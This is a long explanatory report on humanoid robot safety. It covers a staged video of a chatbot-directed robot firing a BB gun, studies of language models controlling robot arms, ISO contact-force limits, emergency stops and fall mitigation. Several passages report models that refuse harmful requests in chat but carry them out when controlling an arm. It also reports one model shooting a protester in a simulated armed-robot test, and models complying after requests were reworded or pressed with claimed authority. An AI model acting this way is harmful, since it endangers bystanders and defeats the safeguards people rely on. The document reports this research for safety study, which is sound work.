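Barez argues that robots need safeguards that work even when the AI is wrong, such as zones around people that the arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. The model's judgement is hard to rely on because the same action can be safe in one place and dangerous in another. In Barez's example, pouring from a kettle involves the same tilt and flow whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

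Some physical safeguards would not have protected Howell. A limit on arm speed would still let the robot squeeze the trigger slowly, and a zone that keeps the arm away from people would not stop a pellet. An unloaded gun would have worked, as would a trigger lock that only a person at the scene could open. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* separates semantic safety, which covers the model's understanding of what is dangerous, from physical and operational safety, and presents the three as layers that can each block a hazard. Max's refusals belong to the semantic layer, the only one the published accounts describe.

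The company that supplies a chatbot can also withdraw it. OpenAI cut off STS 3D for violating its policies, but by then the rifle could already shoot.

### Controlled tests of robots that language models direct

Researchers have more carefully tested whether language models accept harmful instructions, in some cases without using a robot. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* describes a study in which every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models also rated some impossible tasks as feasible, such as identifying criminals by their appearance, according to PsyPost's *LLM-powered robots are prone to discriminatory and dangerous behavior*. The experiments were simulated, and the researchers acknowledged that real robots have additional components. Nakao and Takemoto also collected only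 plans. Their 270 instructions included ignoring an emergency alarm and giving one patient another's medicine.

Other researchers let the models act. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave models the same five harmful tasks as text and as instructions to a two-armed robot. One was to stab a doll. The others sound ordinary but are dangerous because of the objects involved, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) used three household tasks, including putting a knife in a toy basket. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) used innocent instructions that the scene made dangerous, such as to light a candle below a curtain. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put the models in charge of an armed delivery robot that nobody told to shoot.

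| Study | Size | Main result | Did a real robot move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakao and Takemoto | 72 models, 270 instructions | Models violated medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average | No |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 models, 6 of them also on the real robot | Models refused 73% of text requests, but 18% of 612 real trials when they set hand positions and 41% of 252 when they set joint angles | Yes |
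| Grover | 1 model, 15 harmful trials | The model refused none and completed the harm in 4 | Yes |
| Alt | 6 models, 11,480 episodes | Unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% in control of a simulated arm | No |
| Kezin and colleagues | 5 models | One model shot a protester in 21 of 30 runs, and three models never shot anyone | No |

The results on real arms are the most relevant to Max because they show that a model's refusals in conversation can predict little about what it will do when it controls a robot. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, refused every text request that Sun and colleagues gave it but did not refuse in any of its trials on the real robot. A robot can still fail when its model rarely refuses, because a clumsy arm often drops the object or misses. In Grover's trials, the model attempted the harm every time, and all 11 failures came from problems with manipulation.

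Grover's explanation is that the control program has no step for deciding whether the robot should do the task. It repeatedly prompts the model for the next motion towards the user's goal, and the only alternative to giving one is a command for goals that the robot cannot achieve. Across 464 such prompts, three responses mentioned the harm. The responses contained 44 cautious sentences, but 42 of them were about the robot's own motion, such as not dragging the blade.

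Grover then showed the same model, GPT-6 Astra, the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of the 15 harmless ones. A control program could run this check before the first movement and stop if the model declined. The result is promising, but Grover tested the check on recorded images rather than in a running robot, and the instructions made the hazards obvious. The check also would not have stopped a helper from pressing a button.

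The models' failure to recognise the hazard also explains part of the gap. Models went along with the burner task in 174 runs and never mentioned pressure, fire or an explosion in any of them, although the same models name these dangers in text. Two OpenAI models described the doll as a bag. In other cases a model read the labels on bleach and ammonia and still tried to pour them into one cup.

The models refused most often when a task looked violent. On the real robot, they declined 70 of 118 trials with the doll, 8 of 254 with the burner or a power bank in water, and none of 120 with a screwdriver in a toaster. They refused the doll task most often even though a doll feels nothing and a bursting can may injure anyone in the room. Nakao and Takemoto similarly found that models refused openly destructive instructions more readily than plausible-sounding ones about medical devices or delays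 in an emergency. A request to shoot a man is also openly violent, so the InsideAI video tests a kind of harm that models are relatively good at recognising.

In Alt's results, however, the rise in unsafe actions came entirely from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, and the two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10% in every setting. One of those was GPT-6 Astra, which refused nothing in Grover's trials.

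The difference probably lies in how the researchers connected the model to the robot. Alt supplied ready-made skills such as "pick" and "pour", so the model did not have to work out each motion, and a command for speaking to the operator, so it could decline and explain why. Grover's program offered neither. This remains a hypothesis, because the tasks also differed and nobody has yet changed one of these features at a time. It does suggest that "ChatGPT in a robot" is too vague a description to support a conclusion about safety, because the same model can refuse or comply depending on the program around it.

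The video could not show how often caution keeps a robot from completing harmless tasks. The two OpenAI models in Alt's study left between 19% and 28% of such tasks unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid, though some of these failures came from the simulated arm rather than from caution. Alt, Grover, and Nakao and Takemoto all included harmless requests because a robot that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful instructions but be useless in a kitchen.

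The case of the armed delivery robot is the closest match to the video, though nobody asked that robot to shoot. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance, then continued the delivery. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Google's Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker, though people may disagree about whether that was wrong. Three other models never fired, so we can't infer much about other chatbots from one chatbot's result.

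InsideAI recast a refused request as make-believe, which none of these studies did. When a model declined a request in Alt's tests, a scripted operator repeated it up to three times, first with reassurance and then with a claim to authority. The models then complied in 10% of cases in chat and 22% when they controlled a simulated robot step by step, though the two OpenAI models never did. Barez describes tests closer to the video, in which AI-controlled robots, including a commercial robot dog, rejected directly malicious commands but accepted hazardous ones after the researchers reworded them. Barez's article gives no success rates, so it supports the claim that the weakness exists in real systems but does not show how common it is.

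The studies also share weaknesses. The robots that physically moved were arms at a table, not humanoids, and the targets were objects. Sun and colleagues, Grover and Alt all used the same control software, which is described in *Inspect Robots* (2026). That paper reports similarly low refusal rates for three of the doll study's other tasks, but it used the same type of robot and some of the same models, so it adds little independent support. However, Alt also ran one model through a second program and got nearly the same number of unsafe episodes. Other language models judged many of the results, and Sun and colleagues used only one wording for each task.

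### The defence of the video as a warning

The case for the video is that a vivid scene can warn people about a real weakness that few would read about in a research paper. More than a million people had watched it by 21 December 2025, and the makers used a BB gun rather than a firearm. The helper's role was at least partly known. Buckley argues that even if the makers staged this scene, it still shows how easily chatbots can stray from their intended behaviour.

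Buckley's argument does not work as it stands. If a person fired the gun, the footage illustrates the weakness but is not evidence for it. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a study Buckley mentions in which chatbots in children's toys would explain how to light matches. Illustrating a real weakness can still be useful, as when a fire service burns a mock living room for the cameras, but a staged demonstration does not count as a real incident.

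The video also has to warn people about the right danger. It gives the impression that a robot becomes dangerous when someone tricks it. In the trials by Grover and by Sun and colleagues, robot arms attempted harmful tasks on a plain request, without being tricked. A parent who had seen the video might keep pranksters away from a household robot but still tell it to clear a knife off the worktop without checking where it would put the knife.

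Video creators also have reasons to make such scenes more dramatic than the evidence supports. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that groups worried about AI now pay for videos on the subject. Drew Spartz, who runs a channel for such videos, said that his video on a chatbot experiment failed until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. He had found the murder detail in the research paper, so the new title had some basis.

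There is no evidence that any group paid InsideAI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funds videos about it, lists a video called *ChatGPT in a robot does exactly what experts warned* (2025), dated two months before the BB gun reports. The listing does not include a maker or sponsor, and the similar title does not establish a connection to InsideAI.

The defence is strongest where the makers are open about the staging, but telling viewers that there was a helper is of limited use if they do not learn what the helper did. One viewer quoted by Lam called the scene "a staged demonstration" and still took it as proof that someone had persuaded the robot. An on-screen caption identifying who started the arm's movement would have prevented that mistake without making the scene less striking.

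## How badly a person could be hurt, and whether the robot can be stopped

The BB pellet did not injure the presenter of the InsideAI video. In most of the street and shop incidents, the danger came from the robot's own limbs. The harm a limb can do depends on its speed, the mass behind it and the part of the person's body it hits. Factory engineers have a formula that combines these factors, and although it wasn't designed for humanoids, it shows which facts about an incident matter most.

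### The speed limit for robots that may touch people

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016 for robot arms that work beside people without a fence. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, give it as

v = F / √(μ × k)

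Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, and F is the largest force the specification allows on a given part of the body. The stiffness k is the force it takes to compress that part by a given distance. The reduced mass μ combines the effective mass of the robot, M, with that of the body part, m:

μ = (M × m) / (M + m)

Effective mass is the part of a machine's or body's mass that contributes to an impact. For a robot arm, the specification counts half the mass of all moving parts plus the full mass of the load. For a person's forearm, it uses 2 kilograms, although a forearm weighs about 1.4, because part of the upper arm recoils with it.

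Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the formula by modelling the collision as two blocks with a spring between them. The robot's block moves towards the person's and compresses the spring until both blocks travel at the same speed. At that moment the force is greatest and the spring holds an energy of ½μv². The body part can store F²/2k before the force exceeds the limit, so setting the two energies equal gives the permitted speed. Whether the robot bounces off afterwards doesn't affect the limit, because the force has already peaked.

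Their example is the Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kilograms when it carries nothing. The specification allows a force of 65 newtons on a face, which has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms. The reduced mass is therefore 2.45 kilograms, and

v = 65 / √(2.45 × 75,000) ≈ 0.15 metres per second

An adult walks about ten times as fast. At the limit, the face absorbs 0.028 joules, roughly the energy of a one-euro coin dropped from 38 centimetres.

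The table gives the same calculation for other parts of the body. For every part except the head, the specification allows twice the listed force if the contact lasts less than half a second, and the middle column includes that allowance.

| Body part | Force limit | Highest speed if the part can recoil | Highest speed if the part is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
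| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 0.21 m/s | 0.14 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 1.00 m/s | 0.47 m/s |
| Pelvis | 180 N | 1.03 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

The last column uses a stricter method than the specification does. A hand pinned against a table cannot move away, so Zanella and colleagues use the robot's full effective mass instead of the reduced mass. They argue that the specification may understate the risk in such cases, because it lowers the permitted force but leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

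Trapping matters more with a heavier robot. The Unitree H1 weighs 47 kilograms, and if the whole machine is moving, the half-mass rule gives it an effective mass of 23.5 kilograms. The permitted speed for hitting a face that is free to recoil falls only slightly, from 0.15 to 0.12 metres per second, because the head moves away before much of the extra mass can act on it. If there is a wall behind the head, the permitted speed halves, from 0.10 to 0.05 metres per second.

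The robot's shape matters too, because the specification also limits pressure, which is force divided by area. A fingertip or the corner of a tray can exceed that limit with a fairly gentle push. Where pressure is the limiting factor, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, according to Zanella and colleagues. A robot that is acceptable with empty hands may therefore be unacceptable once it picks up a fork. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot installations, adopts the specification's contact limits unchanged but no longer treats any robot as collaborative in itself. Engineers can only validate a particular application, including its tools, its speeds and the people nearby.

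### Whom the limits were derived for

The limits apply to adults at work. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the pressure limits come from an experiment on 100 healthy adults. Researchers pressed on 29 points of the body until each volunteer began to feel pain. The pressure limits correspond to the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers would already have begun to feel pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications, and the reviewers set them below the level of even minor injury.

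Later experiments at Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, added data on impacts. Researchers struck and pinched more than 100 people with a pendulum and a pressure-testing device, and calculated limits for brief and sustained contact at all 29 points. Neither set of experiments provides limits for children.

A child's head is outside the intended use for a second reason. DGUV tells engineers to arrange the workplace so that the robot cannot touch anyone's head, even under foreseeable misuse. If they cannot fully achieve this, they must minimise such contact and measure the forces, and the robot must never be able to hit the eyes or larynx. The value for the face is therefore a last resort and does not permit a robot to routinely bump into people at that speed. ISO's draft *Safety of machinery* standard on contact with moving parts gives limits only for the body up to the shoulders.

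At a street show, no workbench layout can keep children's heads out of the robot's reach. A four-year-old's face is at about the height of an adult's pelvis. For an arm with the Panda's mass, the speed limit is 1.03 metres per second if it can hit only adult pelvises, which is nearly seven times the limit for an adult face. A routine that a venue tested with adult staff could meet every limit and still be dangerous to a child. The DGUV guidance doesn't cover household or service robots.

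A falling robot breaks the model's assumptions altogether. The formula describes an arm at a known speed that touches one part of a person and then, usually, stops. A falling humanoid gains speed all the way down, most of its body moves, and it may pin the person to the floor. If a robot of height L tips over stiffly, like a felled pole, its top reaches the floor at

v = √(3 × g × L)

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot as tall as the H1, about 1.8 metres, this gives 7.3 metres per second, almost 50 times the limit for the Panda against a face. A real robot usually bends at the knees and hips, which slows the fall, but no plausible correction brings it near the limit.

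### What "100 newtons" means for a kick

Press reports put the force of the kick that hit a boy in Urumqi in June 2026 at "100 newtons", but no measurement behind the figure appears to be public. A steady push of 100 newtons is about the weight of 10 kilograms, and the specification allows up to 110 newtons in a sustained push on an adult's abdomen. If the kick is treated as a steady push, it would have been within that limit, although the boy crouched in pain.

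The number says little because the force of an impact depends on how quickly the foot comes to rest:

average force = effective mass × change in speed / contact time

If a foot with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits a person at 5 metres a second (both values are invented) and the body stops it in 0.15 seconds, the average force is 100 newtons. If the foot stops in 0.02 seconds, perhaps because it hits a rib instead of the soft part of the belly, the average force is 750 newtons and the peak is higher. The motors don't need to be able to push nearly that hard, since most of the force comes from the speed the leg has already gained.

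In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre onto a force sensor. At rest, the weight presses down with 49 newtons, but the impact peaked at 86,800 newtons, nearly 1,800 times as much. A 12-millimetre layer of material that stiffens when struck reduced the peak to 11,200 newtons. A kick to a person would not produce such peaks, because a human body is much softer than the test rig, but the experiment shows why a single figure in newtons is useless without the contact time. To estimate the severity of the kick in Urumqi, an investigator would need the speed of the foot and the effective mass of the leg. The speed can be worked out from a clip if the frame rate and the robot's size are known, and the maker could calculate the effective mass.

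### The safety lawsuit against Figure AI

The most serious public claims about how hard a humanoid can hit come from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him after he warned its leaders that the robots were dangerous. According to his complaint, tests of a Figure robot produced impacts twenty times as strong as a pain threshold, and he estimated the force at more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door.

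Figure denies the allegations and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. The dispute was still attracting attention in December 2026, when *Leader spotlight* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), a profile of Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, listed the lawsuit among its subjects. No court appears to have ruled on whether the claims about the robot are true.

Gruendel's former job gave him access to information that outsiders lack, so his account deserves more weight than a guess based on a video. But he and Figure are both parties to the dispute, and the test data do not appear to be public. To check his account, an independent engineer would need to know the robot's speed, which part of it struck, what surface it struck and the pain threshold used for comparison.

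Gruendel's two multiples can't be converted into newtons until someone publishes the threshold he used, and the choice of threshold changes the result considerably. If both multiples describe the same impact and he used the specification's 130 newtons for the skull, the impact was 2,600 newtons, and a skull would have to break at less than 1,300. If he used the 280 newtons that the specification allows in a brief blow to the chest or hand, the impact was 5,600 newtons, and the skull would have to break at less than 2,800.

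The gash in the refrigerator door is weaker evidence about injuries. News reports disagree on its depth, and even an exact depth would be hard to interpret, because a hard edge can cut thin steel with a force that a broad, padded surface would spread out. If the event happened as alleged, it shows that the robot could make a violent movement its engineers did not intend, but not how often that happened or how hard the robot would have hit a person.

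How likely a robot with that much force is to injure someone depends partly on whether anything can stop it in time.

### Which parts of an emergency stop can be certified

An ordinary emergency stop opens switches called contactors, which cut the power to the motors. A walking robot would fall if its power were cut, so it needs an active safe state instead. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined how much of an ordinary safety system still applies to a walking robot. They work for Siemens, which makes such systems.

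The team built a work cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, in which a Unitree G1 carried one-inch cubes between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closed off most of the cell. They placed a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through, across the open side. When a person interrupts a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless command to halt and stand still. The robot may move again only after someone confirms that it is safe.

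Engineers divide such a system into detection, evaluation and reaction, and the researchers listed how long each step takes:

| Step | Time | Can engineers certify it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain registers the person | 11 ms | Yes |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Wireless command reaches the robot | 30–39 ms, with a limit of 192 ms | Yes |
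| Robot's computer handles the command | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot comes to a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms | No |

Certification requires an estimate of how often a part will fail dangerously. For comparison, the researchers cite a Siemens emergency stop that cuts power with two contactors. The complete chain fails dangerously about seven times in a billion hours, which meets the highest performance level in the relevant machinery standard. The contactors are easy to assess because they have one function and a known service life. In the humanoid cell, a wireless command and the robot's balancing program replace them. Nobody has established how often the program fails, and it runs on an ordinary computer that does not meet the requirements for safety hardware.

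The researchers do not claim that their own cell is certified. They quote the reference system's failure rate to illustrate the method, and rating the detection and evaluation parts of this cell would need a fresh calculation. The result is still useful because it shows what certification leaves out. A buyer who reads that a humanoid installation uses certified safety components should ask whether the certificate also covers what the robot does after it receives the command, which at present it cannot.

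A humanoid that stops too abruptly can tip over, so braking harder does not reliably make it safer, as it does with a conventional machine. The best time for a stop command is when both feet are on the ground. If one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Its stopping time therefore depends on when someone presses the button, and safety calculations have to use the longest stopping time.

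The balancing program can also fail after the robot has stopped. The researchers treat this as a separate hazard. It has no accepted failure rate, and no standard covers it.

### How far away people have to stay

The researchers add up the slowest times and arrive at a worst-case response of about 1.1 seconds, nearly all of it the robot's own stopping time. The standard ISO 13855 turns this into a distance between the light curtain and the hazard:

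S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1,600 millimetres a second for walking. T is the total response time. C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. With C set to zero,

S = 1,600 × 1.1 = 1,760 millimetres

or 1.76 metres, which is more than the cell's 1.5-metre width. If the curtain ran along the edge of a long side, a person could walk through it and reach the robot anywhere in the cell before it had stopped. The remedy is to mount the curtain further out, which takes up floor space that a small workshop may not have.

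The 1.76 metres is a lower bound. In practice C is positive, because it is eight times the difference between the smallest object the curtain can detect and 14 millimetres. The 1.1-second total also appears to include the 39-millisecond wireless delay that the team measured, rather than the 192 milliseconds that can pass before the system treats the connection as lost. The standard's formula was made for machines that stay in place, whereas a humanoid may be walking towards the person. The speeds of the robot and the child in the table are invented.

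| Situation | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Adult walks up, C = 0 | 1.76 m |
| The curtain detects only objects of 30 mm or more | 1.89 m |
| C = 0, but the wireless command takes the full 192 ms | 2.04 m |
| C = 0, and the robot walks towards the person at 0.5 m/s | 2.31 m |
| C = 0, and a child runs up at 3 m/s | 3.30 m |

For a street show, these distances are minimums, and they apply only with a light curtain or something equally fast. An attendant with a remote control is slower because they have to notice the problem and then press the button. A kick can land within a fraction of a second, too soon for anyone to stop it once it has started. This is consistent with what the rental company said after the accident in Linyi. Keeping spectators at a distance protects them from the first blow, while the stop button mainly limits what happens afterwards.

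The Siemens team also tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They switched off the wireless access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged a network cable and stopped the controller, three times each. In all twelve trials the G1 came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds, and it never fell.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but twelve trials cannot show that it is reliable. If the robot fell in 22% of such stops, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing twelve in a row without a fall. The trials also used only one cell and one task. The researchers left measuring false alarms and stopping distance at different speeds to a later study.

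### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

A humanoid in the middle of a movement may be unable to stop safely, and it would help to know this before anyone presses the stop button. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether the robot can stop safely. Their method, PRISM, starts from a fixed emergency routine in which the robot plants both feet, stands upright and brings its arms into a set position beside its body.

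To produce training examples, the researchers recorded a G1 taking an object from a conveyor cart, carrying it elsewhere and releasing it. They loaded moments from these recordings into a simulator and started the emergency routine from each one. If the simulated robot reached the final stance without falling or hitting anything, they labelled the moment safe to stop from. Otherwise, they labelled it unsafe. The network learned to predict the label from the robot's state, so on a working robot it could trigger the stop before the robot enters a position from which stopping would fail.

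Most moments in an ordinary run are easy, and labelling more of them teaches the network little. PRISM therefore finds the kinds of moment where the network makes its largest errors and labels more of those. In simulation, this raised the share of unsafe moments the network recognised from 78.3% to 87.9% with about the same amount of data. A network trained on all moments equally recognised slightly more, 89.2%, but needed about 70% more data.

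Walking was mostly safe. The risk rose while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and in a typical failure its legs stayed still while its upper body hit something during the stop. The emergency routine ignores the surroundings, so the arms move to their final position even if something is in the way, which in a shop could be a customer. The study describes no bystanders in its simulations, but the finding suggests that people should keep clear of a humanoid's arms even during an emergency stop.

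On recordings from the real robot, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe moments and 70.0% of the safe ones. If 300 of 1,000 moments were unsafe, it would miss about 18 of them and raise 210 false alarms. A factory might accept some false alarms, but stopping the robot in almost a third of all safe moments would leave it little time to work. The test covered only five runs. The correct answers also seem to come from replaying the recordings in the simulator, so the percentages measure agreement with simulated stops rather than stops by the real robot.

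The monitor is less accurate in conditions that differ from its training data. When the researchers made the simulated floor less slippery than usual, the monitor recognised 74.7% of unsafe moments, down from 88.8%. If a robot's feet grip too well, its momentum can make it trip when it brakes, and the training data included few such falls. Moving a show from a polished mall floor to rubber matting would be a similar change.

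The researchers write that the monitor can satisfy the demands of SIL 2, the second of four levels on an industrial scale of how dependable a safety function must be. They base this on a setting at which it recognises more than 99% of unsafe moments in simulation, but only 62% of safe ones. Three of the same researchers also worked on the Siemens study, which instead describes the output of such a monitor as a probability and not a guarantee that anyone could certify. The more cautious verdict is better founded, because a safety level also depends on how often the hardware and software fail, which accuracy on a set of test moments does not measure.

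### When the robot falls anyway

If the stop fails or someone does cut the power, the robot comes down, perhaps on a person. A humanoid and an elderly spectator both fell when they collided in Chengdu, so this can happen at a public show. After the impact, the robot's weight is a further danger. A 70-kilogram robot such as Unitree's H2 presses down with about 690 newtons when it lies still, while the contact limit for a trapped chest is 140 newtons. Even 1X's NEO, at 30 kilograms, would press with about 290 newtons. The floor would normally bear part of the weight, but a small child might be unable to push off the remainder. For factory robots, DGUV requires a way for a trapped person to get free, such as a switch that releases the arm's brakes, but releasing the joints of a humanoid lying on someone would not remove its weight.

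Researchers have worked on making falls gentler, mainly to protect the robot. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines two neural networks on a G1. The first monitors the robot's tilt and joint movements for signs that a fall has become unavoidable. In simulation it detected unavoidable falls 0.41 seconds before impact on average, and misclassified 0.06% of stable moments. The second network then takes over from the normal controller and positions the body for landing. It was trained by trial and error on thousands of simulated falls, including slips, trips, shoves and delayed commands.

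The main result is a 68.3% reduction in peak contact force in simulation, from 4,036 to 1,279 newtons, compared with a robot whose walking controller keeps running as it hits the ground. The reduction is 59% compared with a robot that lets its joints go slack but damped, which is a more realistic alternative. On the real G1, the researchers measured impulse, which is force added up over time, and found it was 22.1% lower than with damped joints. That agrees fairly well with the 18% reduction in impulse in their simulation, but it doesn't confirm the reduction in peak force, which they did not report measuring on the real robot.

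All these numbers describe damage to the robot. During training, the network lost points for heavy contact, and the researchers weighted each body part by how expensive and important it was. A blow to the head or hands counted 1,000 times as much as one to the shins or shoulders, and 2,000 times as much as one to the torso, thighs or elbows. The score did not account for harm to a person underneath. The robot learned to protect itself by turning its camera upwards, flipping its hands away from the floor and landing on its elbows or its rigid torso.

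Those are among the worst parts to be hit by for someone lying or standing where the robot lands. The robot also sometimes swivels its waist through 180 degrees as it falls, sweeping its arms around it. Nobody has tested whether SafeFall makes a fall more or less dangerous for bystanders. A lower force on the floor might mean a lower force on a leg in the same place, or the fall might only shift the blow from the robot's head to its elbow. The network cannot steer away from people because it receives no camera images. To protect them, it would need data on where they are and a larger penalty for hitting a child than for breaking a camera.

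A false alarm would also matter more near people than in a laboratory, because the robot would give up its balance unnecessarily. The network checks the robot's state 50 times a second, so a 0.06% error rate spread evenly over an hour would produce about 100 false alarms. The number should be much lower in calm walking, because the rate comes from simulated runs full of disturbances and errors tend to cluster. The researchers saw no false alarms in controlled pushes of the real robot.

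Padding needs no prediction, and it protects both the robot and what it hits. Wang and colleagues, some of whom work for the robot maker EngineAI, covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with the stiffening material from their drop tests. The robot survived more than thirty hard falls with the padding but broke after one or two without it. The padding also reduced the peak pressure on the floor under a falling torso from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals, and the peak pressure when the robot's arm struck a punching bag from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals.

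The punching bag is the closest stand-in for a person in these studies. The specification limits the pressure of a brief blow to 2.8 megapascals on the abdomen and 1.1 on the face. The padded arm exceeded the abdomen limit almost threefold and the face limit about sevenfold. The comparison is rough, because a bag differs from a body and the researchers chose the speed of the blow. A slower arm would stay within the limits, and a padded arm could move faster than a bare one before exceeding them.

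## How commentators interpret the clips

Commentators repeatedly offer four explanations for the clips: the robot turned on someone, the machine malfunctioned, an operator or organiser was careless, or somebody staged the scene. Another common response is that robots should stay away from the public for now, whatever the cause. That recommendation could follow from any of the four explanations.

### The readings and their best cases

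Few named commentators seriously defend the idea that a robot turned on people. It appears mostly in headlines and posts. For example, a Reddit post about the June 2026 kick in Urumqi, which Prada embedded in the piece for Vice, was titled "Robot goes rogue and kicks child". Scott Younker of Tom's Guide came close to defending the idea, writing that the Saratov shop clip was "probably the first time we've seen a robot attempt to defend itself".

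The best evidence for this reading is that the robot in Saratov began kicking in the customer's direction seconds after he pushed it. A program can also choose to harm someone unprompted, as GPT-5.6 did when it shot a protester in a simulated test of an armed delivery robot. But to retaliate, the robot in Saratov would have needed a program that registered the push, connected it with the customer and selected a kick. No account of a street or shop clip describes such a program.

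Kurt Knutsson of Fox News attributes a clip of a tethered Unitree H1 flailing beside two technicians to a malfunction. He says the balance software did not account for the tether, so the sensors registered its pull as a constant fall and the robot's corrections grew more and more violent. This explanation does not require the robot to have a motive, and it matches a known weakness of such controllers. However, Knutsson credits it to engineers and "investigators" without naming any.

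During a test in the Chinese city of Shaoxing on 7 September 2026, a humanoid suddenly kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand, and the operator dodged a second kick, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026). The developers blamed a fault in the control system's feedback or a badly calibrated motion sensor. Either could make a leg swing without warning, but neither explains why the foot hit the remote. That may have been chance, since an operator who stands within reach and holds a remote out in front puts it where a kick is likely to land.

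Writing in ScienceAlert about the February 2025 festival lunge, robotics researchers Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska focus on the people in charge. They argue that remotely operated robots could be even more dangerous than those with AI features, because operators may lack training, react late or lose concentration. They propose systems that monitor an operator's attention, like those London installed in heavy goods vehicles in 2024. The best argument for blaming people is that they decide where the robot performs and how close the audience stands, even if a fault causes the movement. But Strathearn and Sobolewska identify no mistake by the festival's operator, so they describe a general risk rather than explain the lunge.

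Younker concluded that the Saratov clip was "likely faked" as an advertisement. A stunt would explain why the woman behind the counter stayed calm and why the kicks missed, although the customer's dodge explains the misses equally well.

Lance Ulanoff argues for keeping robots away from people in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, a TechRadar column on the Urumqi kick. Ulanoff's explanation is that such robots usually combine remote control with stored moves, and "someone miscalculated". Whatever caused the kick, a machine about 4 feet tall that weighs 77 pounds (35 kilograms) can hurt a child, and Ulanoff writes that nobody can assume people know enough to get out of its way.

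The column's headline is a call for separation until robots are "100% safe". No machine meets that standard, and no test could show that one did. The column's closing advice, to keep a clear perimeter around the robot at all times, is much easier to defend. Ulanoff does not oppose the technology and hopes to have a robot at home someday.

In Ticong's eWeek report on the robot that embraced a student in Xi'an, Gao Huan combines two of these readings, suspecting a control fault or too few safeguards at the venue. Gao's main question was why the robot could still reach a person after it began to misbehave. Like Ulanoff's argument for distance, that question does not depend on the cause.

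### How wording implies a cause

"Attacked" implies that the robot had a target. "Lost its temper" attributes an emotion to the robot and usually implies that something provoked it. The more neutral-sounding "malfunctioned" implies that something broke, which would be false if the robot played back a stored kick as intended. "The robot's foot hit the boy" describes the contact without giving a cause.

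A headline can imply a different cause from the text below it. In July 2026, Sputnik Arabic published *روبوت يفقد أعصابه في أول يوم عمل ويضرب زملائه* (2026), or "Robot loses its temper on first day of work and hits its colleagues". The summary describes a humanoid that went out of control during a test run, but the words "first day" and "colleagues" make the incident sound like a quarrel at work.

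Two articles from mid-September 2026 may describe the Shaoxing test. In *Un robot devient fou et se déchaîne (encore) sur un humain*, Filankembo (2026) describes a robot that "goes mad" and repeatedly kicks and punches an engineer, whereas RT en Español describes two kicks. The word "encore" (again) in the title also makes separate accidents with different robots look like a pattern. Organiser's *Humanoid robot’s attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) has a cautious headline, but its web address contains "attacks its own engineer". Web addresses often preserve an earlier headline, so an editor may have toned down the original.

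Headlines about the Saratov and Urumqi clips add to the known facts. In Saratov, the robot kicked after a customer pushed it and an employee apparently touched it, and the kicks hit nobody. *Humanoid Robot Attacks Man After Being Pushed At Russian Electronics Store* (Ameesha S, 2026) calls this an attack. In Urumqi, the robot's foot hit a boy who leaned in during a martial arts show. *Робот случайно ударил ребёнка во время шоу в Китае* ("Robot accidentally hit a child during a show in China", Life.ru, 2026) calls this an accident. Nobody has established the cause in either case. The table includes both headlines.

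| Clip | Wording of the headline | What it adds to the known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Saratov | "Attacks man after being pushed" (Ameesha S) | The robot aimed at the man because he pushed it |
| Saratov | "Fights back" (Tom's Guide) | The robot was defending itself |
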